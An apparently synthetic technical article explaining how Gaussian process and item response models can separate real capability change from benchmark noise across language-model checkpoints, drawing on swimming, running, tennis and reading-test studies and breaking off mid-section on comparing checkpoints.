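# Gaussian process trend models for model checkpoints: separating capability change from benchmark noise

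## Checkpoints, noisy scores and Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process trend model uses slightly inaccurate readings of a quantity to estimate how that quantity changed over time. For a language model, the quantity is what the model can do and the readings are its test scores. Geostatisticians call the method kriging and machine-learning researchers call it Gaussian process regression, according to the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*.

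Suppose a company tests saved copies of a language model, called checkpoints, from three points in its training. The first gets 50 per cent of the questions right, the second 56 and the third 52. The model may have improved and then got worse, or it may have barely changed and the scores moved by luck. A team that thinks the drop is real might go back to the second checkpoint and look for bad data in the later training, but it would be throwing away good training if the drop was luck.

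Chance can easily move a score by this much. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. A model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of about 4 points, so its score on a different set of 164 similar questions would typically be about that far from its long-run average. Two models tested on separate sets of this size would need scores about 11 points apart to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, or about 8 points apart if they answered the same questions. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and a six-point rise is much harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

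Models do sometimes get worse, though. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) estimated the safety of successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a scale where higher means safer. The estimates were 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June and 0.02 for November. Anyone who tested only the June version would have missed the decline. How much of the drop was due to chance depends on the error in each estimate.

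### Checkpoints, benchmarks and repeated testing

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint, sometimes called a snapshot, is a copy of the model saved at one point in that process. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied the last 30 checkpoints of several OLMo 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI has made public. For the model with 13 billion weights, those checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart. Releases are the successive versions that a developer makes available to users, like the versions of GPT-3.5 above. Two releases may differ in data, design and size, whereas neighbouring checkpoints differ only by a stretch of training, so it is safer to assume that scores follow a smooth curve across checkpoints than across releases.

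A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Usually each answer earns 1 or 0, and the score is the average, or accuracy. An evaluation suite is a group of benchmarks that a team runs together. Heineman and colleagues used 30 benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Developers score their models repeatedly because training is expensive and they want to make decisions before paying for all of it. A team choosing between two datasets will often train a small model on each, compare the scores and use the winner for the large model. Random movement in the scores can reverse that choice. Heineman and colleagues found that over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion weights, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points. If the scores for two datasets differ by one point, the winner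 may depend on which checkpoint the team picked.

Safety evaluators also test checkpoints because some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, call for extra safeguards, and developers want to know about them early. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then sets the risk level from the release candidate's abilities and the trend leading up to it. xAI also ran safety evaluations throughout training, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Both companies publish results mainly for the final checkpoint, so outsiders rarely see the trend.

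The snapshots in such a series can also be different kinds of model. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions scores lower than its knowledge would allow. A trend line from that version to the final one would mix a change in ability with a change in how often the model refuses.

### The basic model

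The trend model splits each score into two parts:

$$y_i = f(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the position of checkpoint $i$ in the training run, usually measured in steps, and $y_i$ is its score. The function $f$ is the latent capability curve, the unobserved ability that the scores are taken to reflect. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ represents whatever pushed the score above or below the curve.

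In the example, the three values of $y$ are 50, 56 and 52, and the values of $f$ are unknown. They might be 50, 56 and 52, with no noise, or they might be 52, 53 and 53, with noise of −2, +3 and −1. Infinitely many other splits fit the scores equally well, so to separate $f$ from the noise, the analyst has to add assumptions about which curves are plausible and how large the noise tends to be.

The standard model for the noise is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma_n^2$. This variance, which geostatisticians call the nugget, covers everything the smooth curve does not explain, including differences in a model's answers between runs and the luck of which questions the test contains. A noise variance of 16 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 points, about the size of the error in the HumanEval example.

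### Gaussian processes and kernels

The analyst models the curve with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. The curve's values at any set of points must be jointly normal, meaning that each value, and any weighted sum of the values, follows a normal distribution. This keeps the mathematics manageable, because a list of means and a table of covariances describe a joint normal distribution completely.

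Two functions therefore define the process. The mean function, $m(t)$, is the height the analyst expects the curve to have at $t$ before seeing any scores. It can be a flat line or a rising one. The choice matters most where there are few scores, because the estimate moves back towards the mean function there. With a flat mean function, a forecast far beyond the last checkpoint will return to that level even if the model had been improving steadily.

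The other function is the kernel, $k(t, t')$. It gives the covariance between the curve's values at two points, and so determines how strongly they are correlated. If the curve lies above the mean function at step 10,000, a high correlation makes it likely to lie above it at step 11,000 too. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe the squared exponential as probably the most widely used kernel in their field:

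$$k(t, t') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(t - t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

$\sigma_f$ sets how far the curve typically strays from the mean function. The length scale $\ell$ is the distance along the training axis over which the curve's values stay strongly correlated. The correlation between two points is 0.88 when they are half a length scale apart, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two, and nearly zero at three.

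The curve bends slowly when the length scale is long and can turn within a few checkpoints when it is short. The table compares two length scales for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, with $\sigma_f$ set to 5 points for illustration. Its last column uses Rasmussen and Williams's result that, for this kernel, the curve crosses its mean from below once every $2\pi\ell$ steps on average.

| Length scale | Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints | Typical movement of the curve between them | Average distance between upward crossings |
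|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 0.98 | 1.0 point | 31,000 steps |
| 500 steps | 0.14 | 6.6 points | 3,100 steps |

An analyst using the long length scale must attribute most of the rise from 50 to 56 to noise, because the curve seldom moves that far in 1,000 steps. Under the short length scale, the same rise is an ordinary movement of the curve. Either a short length scale or a large noise variance can therefore account for the same fluctuation, so the trend model is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing those two values.

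The covariance between two different scores is $k(t_i, t_j)$. The model adds the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ only to a score's covariance with itself. According to *Gaussian process regression*, a manual page for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, this addition keeps the calculation valid when two readings have the same position, as happens when someone scores one checkpoint twice. Both scores share the curve's value at that checkpoint, so any difference between them must be noise.

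Squared-exponential curves are extremely smooth, because they are infinitely differentiable. The statistician Michael Stein argued that this smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family of kernels, which Rasmussen and Williams also describe. Matérn kernels have an additional parameter that controls how rough the curve is. Nobody has a theory that determines the right roughness for a language model's training, so Stein's objection may well apply there too.

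The chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls the method nearly unbeatable when the underlying relationship is fairly smooth and the signal is large compared with the noise. Early training can meet these conditions, with scores climbing by tens of points. Conditions are much less favourable late in a run, when a model may gain a point or two while the error in each score is at least as large.

### From accuracy to ability

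So far the curve has been in percentage points. Accuracy counts every question equally, however hard it is, and many analysts prefer to place the curve on a scale of ability. For this they use an item response model, a formula from educational testing that gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the two-parameter version to between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six language models:

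$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Model or checkpoint $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, and question $j$ has difficulty $b_j$ on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a_j$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 62 per cent when the discrimination is 0.5, 73 per cent when it is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2. A question with low discrimination is of little use for telling stronger models from weaker ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

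Converting accuracy to ability changes the shape of a trend. On a test where every question has a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, going from 50 to 56 per cent takes a gain of 0.24 units of ability, while going from 90 to 96 per cent takes 0.98 units, about four times as much for the same six points. A curve that seems to flatten in accuracy may therefore still be rising steadily in ability.

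Truong and colleagues describe a way to combine the two models. A Gaussian process supplies the ability curve, $\theta(t)$, and an item response formula converts the ability at each moment into the probability of a correct answer. They use the simpler one-parameter formula, in which all questions have the same discrimination. The randomness comes from the individual answers, without a separate Gaussian noise term.

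In both formulas, a very weak model's chance of success falls to zero, but a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version adds a term for guessing. The formulas also reduce ability to a single number. As Truong and colleagues note, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) can make a model better at programming and worse at open-ended reasoning. One curve would average the two changes and might show no change. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate model to each benchmark, after finding that models with a single ability across all benchmarks, or with several abilities at once, worked less well.

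### Three assumptions

The simplest trend model assumes stationarity, independent noise and comparable tests. Each assumption is questionable for checkpoint scores.

Stationarity is the assumption that the correlation between two points on the curve depends only on how far apart they are. The squared-exponential kernel is stationary because it depends only on the difference $t - t'$. It therefore treats steps 1,000 and 2,000 as being as strongly correlated as steps 101,000 and 102,000. A model that learned quickly at first and slowly later, or that improved suddenly when its developer changed the training method, would violate the assumption.

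Noise is independent if knowing the error in one checkpoint's score doesn't help predict the error in the next. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the error only to the extent that the noise is independent. Scoring every checkpoint on the same questions would break this assumption, because a set that happens to suit the model raises all its scores together. As Wang points out, this effect isn't visible in the training curve.

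Tests are comparable if a given score represents the same ability throughout the series. Wang gives the example of one model that scores 50 per cent on this year's exam and another that scored 60 per cent on last year's, which may have had easier questions. Tests would also no longer be comparable if the questions changed, answers leaked into the training data, or a second AI model used for marking were updated.

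## How hidden performance curves are estimated for athletes and students

The basic trend model has one curve and one noise term. Researchers who study athletes and students have had to add more terms, because a swimmer's times also depend on the season and the pool, and a pupil's answers on the day and the text. They have tested their models on later results and on simulated data where they knew the true curve.

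### Splitting a career into several curves

Spyropoulou, Hopker and Griffin (2024), in *Modelling between- and within-season trajectories in elite athletic performance data*, studied freestyle swimmers over 100 and 200 metres. For each distance they took the 500 men and 500 women with the fastest personal bests between 2008 and 2023. The women's 100-metre data contain 23,669 swims. The typical woman had about 38 swims, with a range of 5 to 267.

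Their model splits each time into five parts:

$$y = g(\text{age}) + b_i(\text{age}) + h_{ij}(\text{time of season}) + \zeta x + \varepsilon$$

The population curve, $g$, gives the average time at each age. The season-to-season curve, $b_i$, describes how far swimmer $i$ is from that average over the years, and the within-season curve, $h_{ij}$, describes how the swimmer's form rises and falls during season $j$. The variable $x$ is 1 for a 25-metre pool and 0 for a 50-metre pool, so $\zeta$ is the effect of the shorter pool. The noise, $\varepsilon$, is the remaining variation.

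Many different sets of curves could add up to the same times. The model therefore fixes $h$ at zero at the start and end of every season, so that only $b$ can account for a change in the swimmer's level from one new year to the next. The yearly changes in $b$ form a random walk whose steps are drawn independently from a t-distribution. This makes large steps more likely than a normal distribution would, so the curve can follow a sudden loss of form.

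One swimmer in the study improved from about 57 seconds at age 15 to 53 at age 25, but also gained about 2 seconds within each season. Someone comparing her September time with her time the following January might think she had lost half of her progress over the decade.

Five results are too few to estimate a swimmer's curve separately, so the model also uses other swimmers' results. It assumes that a swimmer's curves for different seasons vary around that swimmer's average curve, and that these averages vary around a population average. Suppose swimmers gain an average of 0.3 seconds over a season, with a standard deviation of 1 second across swimmers, and a few races suggest that one swimmer gained 2 seconds, with a standard error of 1 second. A simple model with normal distributions weights the two figures equally and estimates a gain of 1.15 seconds. More races suggesting the same gain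 would move the estimate towards 2 seconds. The model can also estimate a curve for a season in which a swimmer didn't race, using that swimmer's other seasons and everyone else's.

The population curve for 100 metres improved by 2.5 seconds for men and 1.5 seconds for women between the ages of 15 and 20, and was fastest around age 24. Within a season, the population improved by about 0.3 seconds, but three of the six swimmers whose curves appear in the paper improved by between 1 and 2.5 seconds. An adjustment based on the population alone would have missed most of those three swimmers' seasonal change.

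The noise was lopsided, with unusually fast times about as rare as a normal distribution predicts but unusually slow ones much more common. Spyropoulou and colleagues suggest that elite swimmers already race close to their best, while illness, injury or a badly executed race can make them much slower. A model that assumes normal noise would lower its estimate of a swimmer's ability too far after an unusually slow race.

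### Flexible curves can be overconfident

Spyropoulou and colleagues built their curves from splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomial) and a random walk, without choosing a kernel. In *Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Population Modelling of Sport Performances* (2018), Bermon, Metelkina and Rendas used data on elite male runners to compare a Gaussian process, which does not fix the curve's shape, with a parametric model, in which the curve has a fixed formula. The parametric model gave the population a quadratic curve and let each runner depart from it by a quadratic of his own.

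They fitted both models to results from 1997 to 2016, then predicted the races of 2017 one at a time, adding each result to the data before predicting the next. For each race they divided the prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation. The average square of this ratio should be 1. A higher average means the predicted standard deviations were too small, and a lower average means they were too large.

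| Event | Runners | Average results per runner | Parametric model | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 308 | 50 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 800 m | 226 | 54 | 0.77 | 1.40 |
| 1,500 m | 327 | 37 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 5,000 m | 345 | 20 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 m | 181 | 11 | 0.93 | 2.30 |

The Gaussian process was overconfident in all five events. At 10,000 metres, its typical error was about 1.5 times as large as its own uncertainty estimates implied, and about 17 per cent of results fell outside limits meant to contain 95 per cent. That test had fewer than 50 races, so the figure is rough. Sparse data seem to be part of the problem. In one 5,000-metre example, the model fitted a runner's few results closely and then predicted too little variation in the next ones. But overconfidence was second worst at 800 metres, which had the most results per runner.

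The two models also differed in their noise estimates, not only in their curves. The parametric model used a single noise variance for everybody, while the Gaussian process estimated one for each runner. A man who happens to run three similar times will look more consistent than he is, so some of the overconfidence may come from the noise estimates rather than the flexible curves. Estimating a checkpoint series' noise variance from a handful of scores could cause the same problem.

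Bermon and colleagues found that the Gaussian process tracked individual runners better when it had plenty of results, and that the parametric model was more robust otherwise. Both models assumed normal noise, which they thought described the runners' bad days poorly. They thought replacing that assumption would improve the predictions most.

They did not have to assume stationarity, because hundreds of careers showed how strongly performance at one age was correlated with performance at another. The correlation between ages 18 and 20 could differ from the one between 28 and 30, even though both pairs are two years apart. They point out that an analyst with only one curve to learn from has to assume stationarity. Someone with a single training run therefore has to assume it too.

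### Ability from wins and losses

A tennis match has no time on the clock, and the result depends on the opponent. Ingram (2019), in *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling*, gave each player a hidden skill curve, $f(t)$, with a Gaussian process as its prior, and connected the curves to the results with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_i(t) - f_j(t))}}$$

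Truong and colleagues point out that this is the one-parameter item response formula with an opponent's ability in place of a question's difficulty. The same formula underlies ratings of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The tennis method could therefore work for model releases with little change.

Ingram added court surface to a Gaussian process by multiplying a kernel for time by a kernel for surface, although Bermon and colleagues had thought that outside factors did not fit naturally into such a model. With this combined kernel, two performances by the same player are strongly correlated only if they are close in time and on similar surfaces. The fitted correlations between surfaces ranged from 0.72 between grass and indoor hard courts to 0.81 between clay and outdoor hard courts. At the end of 2018, the model rated Rafael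 Nadal almost 150 points above Novak Djokovic on clay but about 20 points above him on grass.

Ingram tested the model by predicting 2,623 men's professional matches from 2018, refitting it after each day's play, and compared it with Elo and Glicko. Elo raises or lowers a player's rating after each match, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising. Glicko also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. Ingram scored the predictions by log loss, which penalises a model for giving the actual winner a low probability. Lower scores are better, and giving both players a 50 per cent chance every time would score 0.693.

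The Gaussian process scored 0.631 with court surfaces and 0.634 without them, compared with 0.635 for the best Glicko model and 0.638 for the best Elo model. The Elo model predicted 64.4 per cent of winners correctly and the Gaussian process with surfaces 63.6 per cent, a difference of about 20 matches. However, the Elo model had data going back to 2002, while the Gaussian process's data began in 2016. Without surfaces, the Gaussian process was barely better than Glicko, a much simpler method, and knowing the surface helped more than the choice of trend model.

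The best length scale for the time-only model was 1,587 days, or more than four years. Ingram also tried adding a second, rougher curve to catch short spells of good or bad form, but it hardly improved the fit, and its length scale was also long, at more than six years.

### Answers that rise and fall together

Estimating students' ability is a different problem because each answer is only right or wrong. A dynamic item response model combines an item response formula with a model of how ability changes. *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) develops one for a reading programme run by the company MetaMetrics and analyses data from 25 students, drawn from a pool of 1,983 in a Mississippi school district.

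In the programme, a student picks an article, the software blanks out some of the words, and the student chooses from four options for each blank. The software selects the blanks afresh every time, so two students almost never get the same question. This means nobody can work out a question's difficulty from other students' answers. The model instead takes the average difficulty from the complexity of the text and lets each question depart from it at random:

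$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - a_s + \varphi_t + \eta_s + \epsilon)}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the student's ability on day $t$, $a_s$ is the average difficulty of article $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the random departure for one question.

The other two terms account for answers that aren't independent. The daily effect, $\varphi_t$, shifts all the answers from one day, because a student who is ill may do badly on every question. The test effect, $\eta_s$, shifts all the answers about one article, because a student who misunderstands it may do badly on all of its blanks. The test effects for each day must add up to zero so that they can be distinguished from the daily effect.

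Leaving out the daily effect can make an estimate look far too precise. Suppose a student answers 40 questions in a day and has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the ability estimate would be about 0.32 units. Wang and colleagues used daily effects with standard deviations between 0.67 and 1 in their simulations. A daily effect with a standard deviation of 0.8 would raise the standard error to 0.86, and even a thousand more questions on the same day couldn't bring it below 0.8. Testing the student on another day would help much more. A checkpoint has something like a daily effect if a small change in its weights affects many of its answers at once.

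In the real data, the daily and test effects were clearly above zero for almost all of the 25 students. The usual assumption that answers are independent was therefore wrong for this programme, although MetaMetrics had no earlier evidence of the problem.

### How ability is allowed to move

Wang and colleagues described the movement of ability with a second equation, which makes theirs a state-space model:

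$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + c(1 - \rho\theta_{t-1})\Delta + w_t$$

Each student's ability grows at a personal rate, $c$, and the term in brackets slows this growth as ability rises. The model caps the time since the last test, $\Delta$, at 14 days because a student may not be learning during a long holiday. The random step, $w_t$, can be negative and tends to be larger after a longer gap. The model therefore predicts growth, but its estimate of ability can fall if the student's answers indicate a decline.

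Some students' ability seemed to drop after a long break. They may have become worse readers or forgotten how to use the software. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

A random walk becomes more uncertain the further it goes. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) warn in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* that this can exaggerate estimates late in a series, such as the extreme ideology scores of US Supreme Court justices near the end of their careers. They instead model the hidden trait with a stationary Gaussian process, which has the same mean and spread at every date. That is reasonable for opinions, which may drift either way. A model in training should improve, so a growth term like the one in the reading model would suit it better than a constant mean.

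Chen and colleagues also put a Gaussian process on each question's response curve, the function that connects the trait to the answer. The standard formulas give this curve an S shape from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues instead started from a straight line and adjusted its shape to fit the data, so a curve can rise and then fall, or level off before it reaches 0 or 1. It should level off above 0, for example, when weak models can guess the answer.

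They applied their model to a monthly survey about the economy and to US Senate votes on abortion. They fitted it to the survey answers from 2014 to 2017 and forecast those of 2018. One month ahead, it predicted 59.7 per cent of answers correctly, against 57.3 per cent for a random-walk model. Twelve months ahead, it predicted 57.2 per cent correctly, against 53.8 per cent for the random walk.

### What the simulations recovered

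A student's true ability can't be observed directly, so both groups tested their models on simulated people whose ability they knew. Wang and colleagues simulated ten students who each answered 40 questions a day for 50 days. The model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true ability 98.3 per cent of the time overall, and between 91 and 100 per cent of the time for individual students, so the intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide. When a student's ability fell, the estimates at first leaned towards growth, then came down as more answers came in.

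Chen and colleagues simulated 100 people over ten periods, with ten new questions in each. Their method's estimates had a correlation with the true traits of 0.96 for questions with two possible answers and 0.98 for questions with five. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for a random-walk model, and 0.86 and 0.93 for a version of their method that estimated each period separately, so connecting the periods improved the estimates.

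In both cases, the researchers simulated data from the same kind of model they then fitted. The results show that the calculations work and that this much data is enough, if ability behaves as the model assumes. A high correlation also doesn't show whether the uncertainty intervals are the right width.

Truong and colleagues ran a smaller simulation to study how to spread out testing. They gave a simulated learner 90 questions, either 30 on each of three dates or 15 on each of six, and fitted a Gaussian process to the answers. Testing on six dates showed the shape of the curve in more detail, but the estimate at each date was less precise. A team with a fixed testing budget must likewise choose between testing a few checkpoints thoroughly and testing many lightly.

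### Which conditions hold for checkpoints

The methods above rely on features of the data that a training run may lack, but a training run also has some advantages that no study of people can match.

| Feature | Athletes and students | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Many subjects to share information | Hundreds of swimmers or runners | Mostly absent, as there may be only one run |
| Recorded conditions | Pool length, court surface | Present for the developer, often absent for outsiders |
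| Fresh events or questions | New races, newly chosen blanks | Usually absent, as every checkpoint gets the same benchmark |
| Slow change | Tennis skill changes over years | Present in some stretches of training but not others |
| Retesting without learning | Students may remember or learn from the test | Better, as testing leaves the weights unchanged |
| Results at any chosen point | Limited to past races and tests | Better, as the developer can go back to any saved checkpoint |

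The shortage of subjects is probably the most serious gap. One training run can't show what a typical run looks like in the way that results from hundreds of runners can show a typical career. A developer with dozens of small runs could use them as Spyropoulou and colleagues used their population of swimmers, but only if the small runs develop in the same way as the large one. Item response models also need many test-takers, because estimating a question's difficulty requires a range of weaker and stronger models.

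Developers can record conditions in more detail than any sports federation, including the training data, the prompt and the marking software, but it is hard to know which of these affect scores. Truong and colleagues recommend a generalisability study, a method from educational testing that varies several conditions together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in scores. For a benchmark, the conditions might be the prompt format, question order and marking rules. Truong and colleagues knew of no such study for AI benchmarks.

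Errors average out over several races because a swimmer's bad start in one doesn't carry over to the next. Giving each checkpoint new questions would also let errors average out, but evaluators would have to put the different tests on one scale. Keeping the same questions makes two checkpoints easier to compare, because neither gets an easier test.

A model's ability may also change less smoothly than a person's. Truong and colleagues warn that a major change in architecture (a model's basic design) can cause a sudden jump in ability. This is mainly a risk between releases.

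Checkpoints are clearly easier to retest than students. The reading programme showed students the right answer after every question, so they learned from the test itself. A language model can learn from examples in its prompt, but that learning disappears when the evaluator starts a new conversation. An evaluator can therefore ask a checkpoint the same questions a hundred times and measure directly how much its answers vary. If the developer later trains the model on those questions, its scores on them no longer cleanly measure ability.

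If someone invents a better test next year, a developer can also run it on every old checkpoint it has kept, whereas a 25-year-old swimmer cannot be retested at age 15.

### Reconstruction, forecasting and artefacts

In their April 2026 roadmap, Truong and colleagues divide the study of changing ability into three levels of difficulty. The easiest is reconstruction, estimating a past trajectory from plenty of observations. They consider this largely solved in principle for people. They describe a dataset of 3,286 undergraduates who made over three million attempts at programming problems, and they fitted five kinds of trajectory model to it, including a Gaussian process. They find that these methods are almost unused for AI. Developers seldom rerun benchmarks on old models or put successive releases on a common scale, so a decline like the one in GPT-3.5's estimated safety can go unnoticed.

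Forecasting is harder because there are no later scores to correct the curve. Wang and colleagues estimated each student's ability twice, once with all the data and once using only the answers available by each day. The day-by-day estimates fluctuated much more. They were closer to the full-data curve than MetaMetrics's existing estimates were, with an average squared error of 0.085 against 0.131, but the full-data curve came from the same model, which gave the day-by-day estimates an advantage. A developer deciding whether to continue a run has only the day-by-day version, so the smooth curve in a report written afterwards will make the decision look easier than it was.

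Forecasts also fail when the process changes. Smooth trajectory models can't predict a switch to a new mixture of training data. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's average error from its computing power and data. They don't predict which questions the model will answer, and they fail when the architecture changes. Truong and colleagues want researchers to register forecasts of future models' performance in advance and score them later, because almost nobody keeps such a record.

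The hardest level is separating a change in ability from an artefact of observation, which is a change in scores caused by how they were measured. For example, when a school's AI tutor picks each question based on a student's earlier answers, the student's accuracy may rise because of learning or because the questions became easier. Benchmark scores have the same problem when test questions leak into the training data or someone updates the AI model that marks the answers.

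For students, Truong and colleagues suggest including some questions without feedback, varying the length of sessions and the gaps between them, and assuming that ability changes smoothly between sessions. The result depends on whether that assumption is true. With checkpoints, evaluators can sometimes check directly by having the updated marker rescore an old checkpoint's saved answers. Any consistent change in the scores must come from the marker.

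The roadmap proposes fitting a Gaussian process with an item response formula to checkpoint scores as a next step. The aim is to reveal plateaus, sudden transitions and declines after further training that are hard to see in the raw scores. However, a smooth kernel could hide the sudden transitions by spreading each one over several checkpoints.

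## Choosing what to estimate and measuring the noise

Before fitting a curve to checkpoint scores, an analyst has to decide what the curve should estimate. This can't be determined from the scores, because the same dip may be noise for one purpose and a real change for another.

### Three meanings of capability

If a checkpoint gets 52 per cent on a test, its "real capability" could mean its score on that fixed test, its general score or the level of its training run.

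The fixed-test score is the average score the checkpoint would get if it answered these same questions repeatedly. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published set of questions, where the only aim is to know those questions.

The general score is the checkpoint's average over all the questions of this kind that the test could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from this much larger, unseen population. People usually mean a rise in the general score when they say that a model has become better at programming.

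The run level is the score the training run has reached, excluding the effect of small fluctuations in the weights. Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may answer some questions differently because of these fluctuations, even though the model learned nothing lasting in between. A team that trains two small models to compare datasets cares about the run level, since it will probably discard both models. A team about to release a checkpoint should care about that checkpoint's general score, because users will get its exact weights, even if they happen to be slightly worse than those of neighbouring checkpoints.

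| Source of variation | Fixed-test score | General score | Run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same question | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| Choice of test questions | Part of the target | Noise | Noise if the claim goes beyond this test |
| Small weight changes between neighbouring checkpoints | Real difference | Real difference | Noise |
| Random starting weights and data order | Real difference | Real difference | Real for this run, but noise when judging a training recipe |

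The run level may not match the score of any saved model. Averaging the weights of several models can also produce a model whose score differs from the average of their scores. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI ran one late stage of training twice with different random seeds. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and a model with their averaged weights scored 69.7. A curve fitted to the two models' scores would have passed well below 69.7.

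### Splitting the variance

Miller showed how to divide the variance of a test score into a part from the questions and a part from the answers. Wang named these parts data noise and prediction noise and measured them on many tests.

Let $A$ be the mark for one answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p(x)$ be the model's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu$ the average of $p(x)$ over all questions of the kind, which is the general score. The gap between a mark and the general score has two parts:

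$$A - \mu = \big(p(x) - \mu\big) + \big(A - p(x)\big)$$

The first bracket is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The second is the luck of one answer. To get the variance, square both sides and average over questions and answers. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because luck averages to zero on every question, and this leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1 - p(x))]}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

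The two parts always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so accuracy determines the total but not the split. For a model that scores 50 per cent, all the variance is data variance if the model always answers the same half of the questions correctly, and all of it is prediction variance if the model has an even chance on every question.

The running example is a test of 500 questions, each answered once, on which a checkpoint scores about 50 per cent. The variance of one mark is 0.25, and dividing by 500 gives the score a variance of 0.0005, or 5 squared percentage points. The standard error is the square root of that, 2.24 percentage points. We assume that prediction noise accounts for 3 of the 5 squared points and data noise for 2.

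That split is plausible but not universal. If the model's chances of success on the questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, the split would be 3.3 to 1.7. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution, with many questions near 0 or 1, fits real tests well. At 50 per cent accuracy, that distribution gives 2.5 each.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but they aren't when a test has many questions about one passage, as in the students' reading programme. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

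### How far repeated answers help

In the running example, collecting $K$ answers to each question reduces the prediction variance to $3/K$ squared points but leaves the data variance at 2. The table shows the standard error for each target. Its last column shows the result of the common mistake of treating every answer as the answer to a new question.

| Answers per question | Standard error, fixed-test score | Standard error, general score | Mistaken pooled figure |
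|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.87 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

With five answers per question, the pooled figure is too large for the fixed-test score and too small for the general score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found larger errors in practice. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each under two prompts. Pooled intervals were about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and half the correct width for new ones.

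Repeating the problems helped less with their models than it would in the running example. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80 per cent of problems. Data variance therefore made up roughly three-quarters of the variance for a typical model, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed its confidence interval for new problems by only 14 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and a low value makes its answers more alike. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of prediction noise. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at a temperature of zero it always gets a question right where its chance was above a half and always wrong where it was below. The prediction variance vanishes, but the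 data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance with one answer per question stays the same. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about programs. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was similar.

Some tests have no prediction noise. Evaluators often test unfinished models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options and grading the most likely one as its answer. The same checkpoint then gets the same score every time, and in the running example all 5 squared points of variance would be data noise. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score instead. This removes the prediction variance without turning it into data variance, but it works only if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

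### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

A trend depends on differences between checkpoints, and the balance of noise is different there. When two checkpoints answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. The luck in their answers is separate, so it adds up:

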